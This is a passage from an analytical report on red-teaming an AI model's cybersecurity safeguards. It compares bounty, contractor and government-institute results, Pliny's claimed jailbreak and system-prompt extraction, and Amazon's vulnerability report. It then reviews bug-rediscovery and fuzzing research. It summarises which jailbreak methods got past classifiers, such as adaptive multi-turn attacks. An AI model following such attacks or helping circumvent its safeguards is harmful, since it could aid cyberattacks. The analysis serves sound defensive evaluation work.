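| ALICE | Outside firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Not published | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request succeeded |

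If each team had one tester working eight-hour days, these figures add up to roughly 1,100 hours. That is well short of Anthropic's stated total of "thousands of hours", so testers whose hours it didn't publish must have done much of the work. Most of the published hours went into attacking Opus 4.8. The bounty's version of Opus 4.8 had the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5, but its first detector had to be trained separately because that detector reads the internal activity of a particular model. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems are similar but not identical.

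The private bounty used Fable 5, but its lack of successes is weak evidence about whether Fable 5 was harder to break than Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. In the public bounty, hunters succeeded about once in 50,000 attempts. At that rate, 2,000 attempts would produce an average of 0.04 successes, so hunters would most likely have found nothing even if each submission followed several unrecorded attempts.

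Testers with little else in common all found weaknesses in tasks that could be part of either attacking or defending a system. Both of the public bounty's successes were on simpler tasks that a defender might also need to do. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not worrying much about the 5% of tasks that its automated attacker completed, and ALICE found inconsistent blocking in the same area. These testers had different payment terms, but this did not lead them to different parts of the system.

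AISI and Trajectory Labs got further. AISI obtained answers about exploiting vulnerabilities, and Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a real one. Both put days of skilled work into developing their attacks. The unnamed partner's result suggests that this work mattered. Like AISI, the partner attacked the launch version of the safeguards with single harmful questions, but it used jailbreaks that were already public, and none worked. AISI developed its own jailbreak and got answers within hours.

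Trajectory Labs' result also depended on timing. The team had developed its attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. A report written before that update would have described the same attack as taking much less effort.

### Did the UK institute find a universal jailbreak?

On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Four days earlier, CNAS had reported that AISI developed a jailbreak within hours. Both accounts are consistent with what AISI told Anthropic, though they seem to conflict.

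AISI's first jailbreak worked only on single questions, and even the extended version couldn't reliably get the model to finish a long task. Some of Anthropic's tasks involve extended work with tools, so the jailbreak didn't meet Anthropic's standard for a universal jailbreak. CNAS never called it universal.

AISI's Fable 5 jailbreak might have counted as universal under the definition in AISI's own trends report, or under the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't apply either definition because AISI did not publish how many different questions the jailbreak worked on or how good the answers were. In this case, "no universal jailbreak" therefore leaves open whether an attacker could get useful answers one at a time.

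Two other statements by Anthropic are harder to reconcile with AISI's findings. On 12 June, Anthropic said that nobody had disclosed to it even a narrow jailbreak of concern that led to a harmful result. On 30 June, it classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far as "minor", a class that covers requests the safeguards block only out of caution. But AISI had reported getting answers to offensive questions about exploitation before the release, and Anthropic treats exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic didn't explain the discrepancy, but it may have meant only reports from the public, or it may have judged that AISI's answers gave an attacker nothing new.

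AISI's results were also provisional, because it was still testing at the release and modifying its attack to handle longer tasks. Because of these changes and the short testing window, AISI warned against using the time and effort it spent to compare Fable 5 with other models. So the few hours it needed for Fable 5, compared with six for GPT-5.5, don't show that Fable 5 was weaker.

### What outsiders found after release

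Fable 5 was public for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. Almost immediately, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on social media that the model had been "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots of information on subjects such as cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what appeared to be the model's hidden system prompt.

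Anthropic replied that none of this was a real jailbreak, which in its view has to give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. It said that Pliny had talked the model out of its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers came from a different model (possibly the fallback, Opus 4.8) and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

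Anthropic was judging an attack on its own product, and SecurityWeek doesn't report an independent check of the answers. The two sides were also measuring different things. Pliny wanted to show that the model would discuss forbidden subjects, which takes only a screenshot. The bounty paid for completed tasks, so the same screenshots would probably have earned nothing. Anthropic doesn't count leaked system prompts either, since it publishes them.

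0DIN, a company that pays outsiders for jailbreaks of many developers' models, tested Fable 5 with jailbreaks from its existing catalogue. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of them worked on the first day, compared with 130 on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. 0DIN has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells a scanner that runs such tests, which it advertises in the same article.

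The fall from 91 to 11 probably overstates the improvement, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. If 0DIN had got through a quarter of its catalogue, for instance, 11 successes would suggest about 44 in a full run. Hall doesn't report the size of the catalogue or the harmful requests used, so we can't calculate a success rate or tell whether any of the 11 got past the cybersecurity classifiers. The unnamed partner's 30 public jailbreaks all failed on cybersecurity requests, so 0DIN's successes may have been on other subjects, where Fable 5 had weaker protection.

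*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) also covered much more than cybersecurity. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used software to make hundreds of thousands of attempts to get the models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attempt counted as a success only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it. Both models resisted most attacks. The successful attacks mainly adapted to the model's responses, while attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed. This fits the contrast between AISI and the unnamed partner, and suggests that a tester who only replays known attacks will miss many of the remaining failures.

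### The Amazon report and the export controls

The finding with the largest consequences came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon shared its report with administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. (Hall instead attributes the shutdown to Pliny's jailbreak, but both Axios and Anthropic trace it to Amazon's report.)

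On 12 June, after failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

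People who knew about the report disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of overconfidence and said it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

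Pre-release testers may well have seen similar behaviour without reporting it as a jailbreak. Anthropic had asked them to complete attacks, and a tester who only got the model to point out ordinary vulnerabilities would not have completed one. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block, which classed finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models or tools can already find them and high-risk otherwise. Amazon's finding was minor by that standard, but its researchers did their work before Anthropic published the list.

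Anthropic has since changed its restrictions again. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so most of what Amazon reported would probably no longer count as a failure.

Amazon's incentives may have affected where it sent the report more than what the report contained. A bounty hunter with the same result would have sent it to Anthropic, which would probably have classed it as minor and perhaps adjusted a classifier. Amazon reported it to the government, and Anthropic withdrew two models within about a day.

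### Two contractors on Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 allows only a partial repeat of the comparison, because its account of the cybersecurity safeguard tests includes no results from AISI or a bounty. It does describe new work by Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs that allows a cleaner comparison than any from June. Both were under contract, attacked the same model on the same tasks, and sent similar numbers of requests.

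Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and reported 11 possible breaks. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some by hand and some automatically, and produced nothing that an attacker could use. Incentives probably don't explain the difference, unless the two contracts had very different terms. More likely, the teams used different methods or different thresholds for reporting a result.

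Anthropic's review of the 11 failures shows how much that threshold matters. Anthropic dismissed one because its policy allows what the model did. In the other ten sessions, Fable 5.1 also gave only help that the policy permits, and six produced no working exploit. The remaining four did, but a second, less capable model supplied critical parts. The same 74 hours therefore produced 11 failures by the testers' count, four if a failure requires a working exploit, and none if Fable 5.1 must produce the exploit alone.

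Anthropic counts none of them as a jailbreak of concern and expects weaker models could do the same without Fable 5.1's help. That may be right, but Anthropic reports no test of it. A real attacker can use two models as easily as a tester can, and would care only whether the exploit worked.

### Staff and outside hunters in browser security

Software companies have much longer records of who found which flaws. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) compared security reports from staff and outside bug hunters for two browsers. Outsiders supplied 48% of the 25,358 valid reports from 2008 to 2022 for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. For Firefox, they supplied 30% of the 6,066 valid reports from 2012 to 2022.

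| | Staff | Outside hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Chromium reports affecting the stable release | 50.1% | 78.9% |
| Share of Firefox reports affecting the stable release | About 46% | 57.8% |
| Most common type of flaw in Chromium | Reading or writing outside a block of memory | Using memory after the program has released it |
| Most common type of flaw in Firefox | Reading or writing outside a block of memory | The same |
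| Part of Chromium most often affected | Blink, which displays web pages | The same |
| Part of Firefox most often affected | The compiler that speeds up JavaScript | The code that handles a page's structure |

Ordinary people use the stable release, while the users of development releases are mostly testers and bug hunters. The bugs the two groups reported also differed in severity and in the programming language of the faulty code. All the differences were statistically significant in both browsers, and Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties complement the work of internal teams.

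With thousands of reports, even a small difference will be statistically significant, so significance is little help in judging size here. Staff and outsiders most often reported the same type of flaw in Firefox and flaws in the same part of Chromium. But they differed greatly in which Chromium releases they focused on. Outsiders concentrated on the finished product, while staff divided their attention about evenly across releases.

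Atefi and colleagues found no evidence that either company's policy offered higher rewards for flaws in the stable release, which would have explained this pattern. They checked while investigating another pattern in the data. Both companies based rewards mainly on severity. Outsiders may have tested the version they already used. Timing may also contribute, since staff can fix flaws during development, and outsiders who test the stable release can then find only what staff missed. Two groups with identical skills and pay would report different flaws if one always searched first.

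Incentives better explain the difference in severity. Outsiders earn more for serious findings, and they reported more of the critical flaws than staff did. But even this difference may not come entirely from the payments, because staff have other duties and the internal reports include flaws found by the companies' own tools, whose targets don't depend on rewards.

Atefi and colleagues also compared outside hunters' reports with 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that real attackers had exploited. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected the stable release, and 71.4% were high severity, compared with 45.3% of outside hunters' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8% of outside hunters' reports. Attackers exploited XPConnect more often than any other part of Firefox, but it seldom appeared in outside hunters' reports.

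These samples are small and include only attacks that somebody noticed. Still, they suggest that a varied group of testers can overlook something that attackers find useful. For Fable 5, the testers' reports can be compared with one another, but there is no published list of what malicious users tried.

### How much of the difference comes from incentives?

Much of the disagreement over Fable 5 was about what counts as a failure. Pliny, Amazon and Anthropic could agree on what the model had written and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the model. Stricter definitions reduced the 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1 to four or none, even though the testers, their pay and the model stayed the same. A reader who compares the headline results of two tests without comparing their definitions may therefore mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in the failures found.

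Among testers with roughly the same goal, skill and method seem to matter more than pay. AISI and the unnamed partner attacked the same safeguards and got opposite results on single questions. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs were both contractors, but only one reported any breaks. Each of these is a single comparison, and Anthropic chose what to publish about it, but both support this conclusion.

Limited access probably explains part of why the public bounty found so few jailbreaks. Its hunters found two in about 1,000 hours, while Trajectory Labs found several in about ten days. The hunters had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic's automated attacker could do both. Anthropic lists these restrictions among the reasons for caution about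 the bounty's results. They would have slowed down a salaried expert just as much, so the difference in results doesn't establish that paying for time works better than paying for results.

Payment terms most clearly affected whether people kept searching. The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic added an hourly-paid engagement to keep participants interested. Hunters who had made 2,000 submissions without a success had good reason to expect nothing from the next hundred, but hourly pay didn't depend on success. The change also came close to a controlled test of payment terms, since many of the same people presumably kept attacking the same model. If Anthropic published the hours and findings from before and after the change, outsiders could begin to separate the effect of pay from that of skill, although the hunters would also have had more practice by then.

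## How often do independent searchers find the same flaw?

Fixing a flaw protects users only if somebody else would have found and misused it. If independent searchers often find the same flaws, a developer that fixes what its testers report also removes much of what attackers would find. If their findings rarely overlap, the testers have probably found only a small share of a large number of flaws, and each fix does little to protect users. Software researchers have argued for more than twenty years about which is closer to the truth.

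### The case against looking for flaws

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared the cost of reporting a flaw with the cost of keeping quiet. A report leads to a patch, but the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users install it late. Reporting therefore brings a certain cost from attacks on unpatched machines, C_pub. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw. If one does, there is a period of secret attacks, which costs C_priv, and then the flaw becomes public and C_pub follows anyway. If p is the probability of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected harm only when

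p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 50%. If they would do a quarter as much, it has to be above 80%.

Rescorla expected p to be very low. If people find flaws at random, the chance that someone finds a particular flaw is at most the share of all flaws found during the software's life. The rate of discovery did not clearly fall as programs aged, which suggested that there were so many flaws that two searchers would seldom find the same one. The argument depends on discovery being random, and Rescorla acknowledged that if everyone found flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find a flaw that one researcher had kept quiet about.

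A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* looked for actual cases. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 listed 182 flaws with a credited reporter. For 14 of them (7.7%), Ozment confirmed from public reports or by email that two or three people had found the flaw independently. The true figure was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every later reporter.

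Ozment also suggested why discovery isn't random. People use similar tools and concentrate on the small part of a product that matters most for security. When somebody identifies a new kind of flaw or target, others look for more. For instance, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries between August and October 2004.

A rate of 7.7% is not negligible, but it would satisfy Rescorla's condition only if secret attacks did at least 12 times as much damage as public ones. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Rescorla's p covers the whole life of the software, while Ozment could count only people who reported a flaw before Microsoft patched it. For these 14 flaws, patches took between 43 days and just over two years.

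The condition is much easier to meet for an AI model that runs on its developer's servers. The developer can update the model for every user at once and needn't publish anything about the flaw, so C_pub is close to zero, and a fix reduces harm at almost any rate of rediscovery. The rate still affects how much a fix is worth, and so how much to spend on searching. For a model that people download, such as gpt-oss-20b, old copies stay in use and Rescorla's worry still applies.

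### Why the published rates differ

Two studies gave very different answers. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, studied 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private group had kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined the records of four products and found that at least two independent parties had reported 340 of 2,679 flaws, or 12.7%.

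| Study | Flaws examined | What counted as rediscovery | Time allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Confirmed independent reports | Until the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 secret exploits | Public disclosure by an outsider | 90 days | 0.87% |
| The same | The same | The same | One year | 5.76% |
| The same | The same | The same | 14 years | About 40% |
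| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in the Chrome browser | Reports from two parties | Until the patch | 10.8% |
| The same | 352 in the Android phone system | The same | The same | 21.9% |
| The same | 472 in the Firefox browser | The same | The same | 14.0% |
| The same | 57 in OpenSSL, an encryption library | The same | The same | 3.5% |

In the RAND rows, the rediscovery rate for a single collection of exploits ranges from under 1% to about 40%, depending on the time limit. But time doesn't explain all the variation between studies. Three months after the first report, people had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with 0.87% for RAND.

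Part of the remaining gap comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated their rates. They divided the 14 years into equal windows, removed flaws that had already become public, and took the median share that outsiders disclosed per window. Medians for short windows don't sum to the median for a longer one. Four windows at 0.87% make about 3.4%, well short of 5.76%. With 30-day windows the median is zero, although outsiders eventually found two-fifths of the flaws.

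The RAND report also contains a survival analysis, which estimates how long an exploit lasts before outsiders find the flaw behind it. It uses the 127 exploits with good enough dates and estimates that a quarter become public within about a year and a half. That is about 17% a year, within the range that Herr and colleagues report. The two RAND analyses don't cover exactly the same exploits, but the widely quoted 5.76% probably makes rediscovery look rarer than it was.

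The definitions differ too. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to the developer, including the developer's own staff and tools. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as rediscovered only once an outsider had made it public, so they would have missed any rediscovery that was kept secret, such as one by a foreign intelligence service. But their exploits resemble what a well-equipped attacker would hold, so their figures come closer to measuring how much of an attacker's stock public searching removes. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap was small because people who build secret exploits look for different flaws or use different methods.

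Both closed and open records of rediscovery have problems. RBS, a company that catalogues software flaws, complained in a 2017 post, now on Flashpoint's website, that nobody could check RAND's closed data. Using open data, Herr and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that 15% to 20% of flaws had a second discoverer within a year. They later found that some of the Chrome duplicates were cases where Google's automated testing system, or one person, had reported the same flaw twice. Their corrections lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points. RBS also found that Microsoft had credited one researcher twice for the same flaw, through two bounty programmes, which looks like a rediscovery in the records.

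Other rediscoveries never reach the records. Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. With 57 flaws in the sample, a few omissions like this could explain OpenSSL's low rate.

### Easy flaws and hidden ones

An average rediscovery rate can also combine two different kinds of flaw. In the browser data that Atefi and colleagues collected, people rediscovered 8.63% of the flaws in Chromium's stable release and 4.26% of those in its development releases. Google took an average of 81 days to patch the stable flaws and 12 days to patch the others. Allowing for the shorter time, people rediscovered development flaws about three times as fast, even though only 198 outsiders reported any, compared with 1,297 for the stable release.

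In Firefox, the rates were 9.27% for stable flaws and 12.37% for development flaws. The development flaws took longer to patch, so the daily rates were about equal, but again fewer people were looking for the development flaws. Atefi and colleagues conclude that testers find and fix many of the easy flaws during development, and that the flaws that reach the public are harder to find.

The chance of rediscovery also falls quickly with time. In the curve Atefi and colleagues fitted for Chromium, the daily chance that somebody rediscovers an unpatched flaw drops by about four-fifths between the first and tenth days after the first report, then declines slowly for months. They infer that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

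Ozment and Rescorla may therefore both be partly right. Ozment's account fits flaws that are easy to find, which several people discover within weeks, so fixing them quickly protects users. Rescorla's account is a better fit for flaws that are hard to find, since a patch may repair something that no attacker would have found before the software went out of use.

A developer can't reliably tell from a flaw's severity whether others are likely to find it too. In both browsers, people rediscovered critical flaws more often than moderate ones, perhaps because critical flaws earn larger bounties. Herr and colleagues report the opposite pattern on Bugcrowd, where 16.9% of the most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% of those in the next tier.

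### When searchers use the same AI tools

Since early 2026, Linux kernel maintainers have seen different people report the same flaw far more often. Kernel developer Willy Tarreau (quoted in Willison, 2026) says the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now receives five to ten a day, most of them correct. Duplicates, which Tarreau says "never happened before", now arrive daily. Greg KH (2026) says in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups report the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

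Some of this would have happened whatever tools people used. Twenty times as many reports make about 400 times as many pairs of reports, and any pair may match. But the timing suggests that the tools also matter. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page warns that several researchers tend to find the same flaw at once when they use AI, "often on the same day", and says to treat such flaws as already public. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* reports that in May Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the duplicates on researchers running the same tools on the same code.

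These are maintainers' impressions, and none of them includes a rate, but they affect how a developer can interpret duplicate reports. A flaw that three people find in a week with the same tool is urgent, because an attacker can run the tool too. But the developer can infer little from those duplicates about how many flaws remain that the tool can't find. Similarly, two AI red-teaming firms that attack a model with similar software may report similar jailbreaks, and the developer has then paid twice for nearly the same search.

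### Estimating how many flaws remain

Researchers can also use the overlap between two searches to estimate the total number of flaws, a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws in a system and team B, working separately, finds 15, of which 3 are also on A's list. Team A had therefore found 3 of B's 15, or 20%. If B's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, A found 20% of the total, which must be 100. As a formula, with n₁ and n₂ for the two teams' counts and m for the overlap:

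N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 3 = 100

Together, the teams know of 20 + 15 − 3 = 32 flaws, so an estimated 68 remain.

The simple formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small, and it gives none at all when the overlap is zero. A version by the statistician Chapman corrects for this:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 21 × 16 / 4 − 1 = 83

This leaves 51 unknown flaws instead of 68. Both estimates are very uncertain because they rest on three shared flaws. Chapman's formula would give a total of 111 flaws if the teams shared two, and 66 if they shared four. The usual approximate 95% interval for the total runs from about 26 to 140, but the total can't be below 32 because the teams have already found that many.

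The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 10 easy flaws, which both teams find, and 200 hard ones, of which each team finds 10 at random. Each team reports 20 flaws. They share the 10 easy flaws and, on average, half a hard one, so the simple formula gives an estimate of 20 × 20 / 10.5, or about 38 flaws. The true number is 210. A developer that trusted the estimate would think the teams had found most of the flaws when they had found about one in seven. The browser data suggest that real software has this mixture of easy and hard flaws.

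When teams search different areas, the estimate tends to be too high instead. Suppose a model has 50 flaws in its cybersecurity safeguards and 50 in its biology safeguards. Team A finds 18 in cybersecurity and 2 in biology, while Team B finds 3 and 12. If each team's finds within each area are random, the teams will share about 1.6 flaws on average, and the simple formula gives about 190 flaws instead of 100. If they shared none, Chapman's formula would give 335.

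Repairs between the two searches have the same effect. If a developer fixes everything A reports before B starts, B can't find the same flaws, so a small overlap doesn't show how many are left. Testing like AISI's work on GPT-5.6 can't give a simple estimate of the remaining flaws, because OpenAI improved the safeguards between rounds.

Real tests may involve all of these problems at once, so a developer often can't tell whether an estimate is too high or too low. The overlap is more useful for estimating how much fixing one team's flaws would limit an attacker. Fixing A's 20 flaws would have removed 3 of the 15 that B found, or 20%, and the share should be similar for an attacker who searches much as B did. Calculating this share doesn't require estimating the total number of flaws or assuming that all flaws are equally easy to find.

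Even if a red team finds most of the flaws an attacker would find, a determined attacker may still succeed, because one working flaw is enough. Suppose the red team's fixes have an 80% chance of removing each flaw the attacker would find, independently of the others. An attacker who would find one flaw then has none left 80% of the time, but an attacker who would find five has none left only 33% of the time.

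### When are two jailbreaks the same flaw?

All these calculations require somebody to decide whether two findings match. In software, people usually do this by looking at the faulty code, although Herr and colleagues note that even there the answer can depend on an analyst's judgement. A jailbreak, by contrast, is text that works on a model, often only some of the time, and nobody can point to the part of the model that failed.

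Gray Swan's contests show how far the answer can move. In the 2025 challenge, the five leading entrants each seem to have broken nearly every combination of model and behaviour. If each combination is one flaw, almost every flaw had at least five discoverers, and the rediscovery rate was close to 100%. In the later contest, the five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked most widely made up only 1.4% of the successes. Four of the groups each came from one participant reusing an idea, so they weren't rediscoveries at all. (Near-copies that worked in fewer scenarios would raise the figure.)

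The average attempt in that contest combined about four of 27 strategies. If people chose four at random, two attacks would share at least one strategy about half the time and all four about once in 17,550. Researchers would therefore report frequent rediscovery if they counted any shared strategy as a match, but almost none if they required an exact match.

The choice also affects the estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the 20 and 15 findings above are jailbreaks with no wording in common. Matching them by wording gives an estimated total of 335 jailbreaks under Chapman's formula. Now suppose A's jailbreaks use eight strategies and B's use six, with five in common. Matching by strategy gives an estimated total of between nine and ten strategies, and the teams have already found nine. The same results could therefore suggest that testing has barely begun or that it is nearly complete.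 A duplicate rate from an AI bounty or contest means little unless the organiser explains how it matched the findings.

### Flaws that several models share

An attack that works on more than one model makes the counting even harder. Software has a similar problem. Rescorla describes flaws that appear in several programs because the programs share an ancestor or a package. Occasionally, separate programmers make the same mistake, as when Internet Explorer and the KDE desktop for Linux both failed to make the same security check. People can usually tell which of these happened by reading the code, but there is no equivalent check for two AI models.

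An attack that breaks one model may also work on another, so people searching a rival's model for flaws are, in effect, searching yours too. The contest results suggest that this exposes weak models more than strong ones, since attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models, while those that beat Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. A developer of a strong model can therefore expect outsiders to have fewer ready-made attacks, although a few old ones still worked on Fable 5.

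When estimating how many flaws remain undiscovered, it is safest to count each model's flaws separately. Two teams may find the same flaws in a model because both tried attacks already circulating for another model. That overlap reflects which attacks are well known, and it would make the estimated total too low, as the shared easy flaws did in the example above.

### Does a fix remove one prompt or a whole family?

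Researchers can count two jailbreaks as the same flaw if one repair stops both. This avoids comparing their wording, but the count then depends on how broad the repair is. A classifier that blocked every question about chemistry would make thousands of chemistry jailbreaks count as one flaw, and it would make the model useless to chemists. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report was a milder case, since the new classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless.

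A narrow fix can leave related flaws in place. In 2015, researchers disclosed a flaw in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files, that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a message. According to Herr and colleagues, the patch left many related flaws open, and people later rediscovered several of them. Attacks on AI models can also survive a fix. Anthropic's update to Fable 5's safeguards stopped Trajectory Labs' attack as written, but Trajectory Labs understood the idea behind it and got the same approach working again in five days.

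Retraining on more examples doesn't necessarily make a repair broader, either. In the experiment Zorz described, the larger collection of attacks gave worse protection, possibly because many of them were rewordings of one another. If attacks that the same repair would fix count as one flaw, the larger collection may have contained fewer flaws, even though it had more distinct wordings.

A developer could measure overlap directly by repairing the model against team A's jailbreaks and then trying team B's. It would also need to rerun B's jailbreaks on the unrepaired model, because many attacks fail on a second attempt. If 12 of B's 15 still work on the old version and 9 of those work on the new one, the repair stopped 3 of 12, or 25%. The developer would also have to run ordinary requests through both versions, since a repair that blocks more of everything would appear to remove more flaws.

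The result would still overstate protection against attackers who adapt. Team B's jailbreaks are fixed texts, but an attacker who meets a refusal can change the wording and try again. To account for this, the developer could give team B another week with the repaired model and count how many of the blocked jailbreaks it gets working again.

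## How quickly do returns from bug hunting fall in software?

A developer can also learn something about the remaining flaws from how quickly a single search finds new ones. Discoveries usually come quickly at first and then slow down, because testers tend to find the common flaws first, leaving the rarer ones.

If a flaw shows up in any one test with probability pᵢ, then the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up the chances of finding each flaw gives the expected number of different flaws after n tests:

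S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A program's most common flaw might show up in one test in 10, the second most common in one in 100, the third in one in 1,000, and so on.

| Tests | Expected number of flaws found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 |

The 90 extra tests needed to go from 10 to 100 find only about one new flaw, and so do the 9,000 needed to go from 1,000 to 10,000. How closely real software resembles this example depends on its mix of common and rare flaws.

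### Failures fall in proportion to testing

A single bug tends to disappear quickly under testing. If it affects one test in 1,000, its chance of surviving 10,000 random tests is about 1 in 22,000. The failure rate of a large program can fall much more slowly. An engineer named Adams reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that their failure rate had fallen roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of testing.

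Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain why. They assume that testers run random tests and fix every bug that causes a failure. After t tests, the commoner bugs have mostly gone, and the much rarer ones hardly ever cause trouble. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that show up about once in t tests. A large program has bugs of every degree of rarity, so as testers remove one group, a slightly rarer group takes its place. The result is

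failure rate ≈ k / t

bugs remaining ≈ N₀ − k × ln t

where N₀ is the number of bugs at the start and k is a constant that depends on the program's initial quality and the scope of the tests.

With k = 10, after 10,000 tests one test in 1,000 fails, and after 20,000 tests one in 2,000 does. Each doubling of the total number of tests removes about seven bugs (10 × ln 2). The first seven after the 10,000th test take another 10,000 tests, and the next seven take 20,000. The formula also implies that testing time limits how reliable a program can become. To get a program to run for 10,000 hours between failures, testers need to run it for 10,000 hours if k is 1 and 100,000 hours if k is 10.

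These figures apply only to tests like the ones already run. Brady and his co-authors write, from their own experience of software development, that a debugging team usually reaches diminishing returns quickly, but the next tester to get the program often finds important bugs quite soon. They recommend that different testers work in parallel instead of one after another. A low failure rate for one team may therefore mean mainly that the team has found most of what its own approach can find.

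### The exponential cost of new flaws

Fuzzing gives the cleanest data on diminishing returns, because a computer does the searching and researchers can count its attempts. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of random inputs to a program and watches for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that each additional flaw in a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines:

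additional flaws ≈ c × log₂(number of machines)

Here c is the number of additional flaws found each time the number of machines doubles. If c is 1, going from one machine to two reveals one more flaw, and so does going from 32 to 64.

Finding the same flaws again takes much less computing than finding new ones. A fuzzer running on twice as many machines finds them in half the time. Böhme and Falk calculate that 512 machines would need less than a minute to produce crashes in 166 test runs, compared with almost six hours for one machine.

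This difference helps a defender who fixes what the search finds. In their example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. Once Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find five more in a month, and might find fewer. But if Google leaves the five unfixed, the attacker needs only about 2.5 million machines to find them in the same time.

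Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by recording ordinary runs and compressing the time, treating an hour on one machine as half an hour on two. Their result therefore applies equally to longer searches, but it overstates how well searches on more machines would do because it ignores the overhead of coordinating them. The evidence is stronger for the amount of code the fuzzers reached than for security flaws. One of the two measures of flaws came from only 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability.

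The exponential growth in testing effort depends on some flaws being much rarer than others. If a program had ten flaws that each showed up in one test in 100, a tester could expect to find 6.3 of them in 100 tests, 8.7 in 200 and 9.9 in 500. Böhme and Falk infer from the shape of their curves that real flaws vary widely in rarity.

Returns also varied between programs. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, the equivalent of 64 machines reached no more code than eight. On an XML library, progress suddenly sped up partway through, and the researchers confirmed this by extending the runs to three months. So progress can speed up again after it has begun to slow, even with the same program and tool.

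### New hunters or longer hours?

People differ from fuzzers in that they run out of ideas and can take their skills elsewhere. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. They found three patterns, each of which they fitted with a power:

- The chance that a hunter makes a k-th find in the same programme is proportional to k^−1.85.
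- The number of flaws found in a programme is proportional to h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters.
- The weekly number of finds, t weeks after launch, is proportional to t^−0.4.
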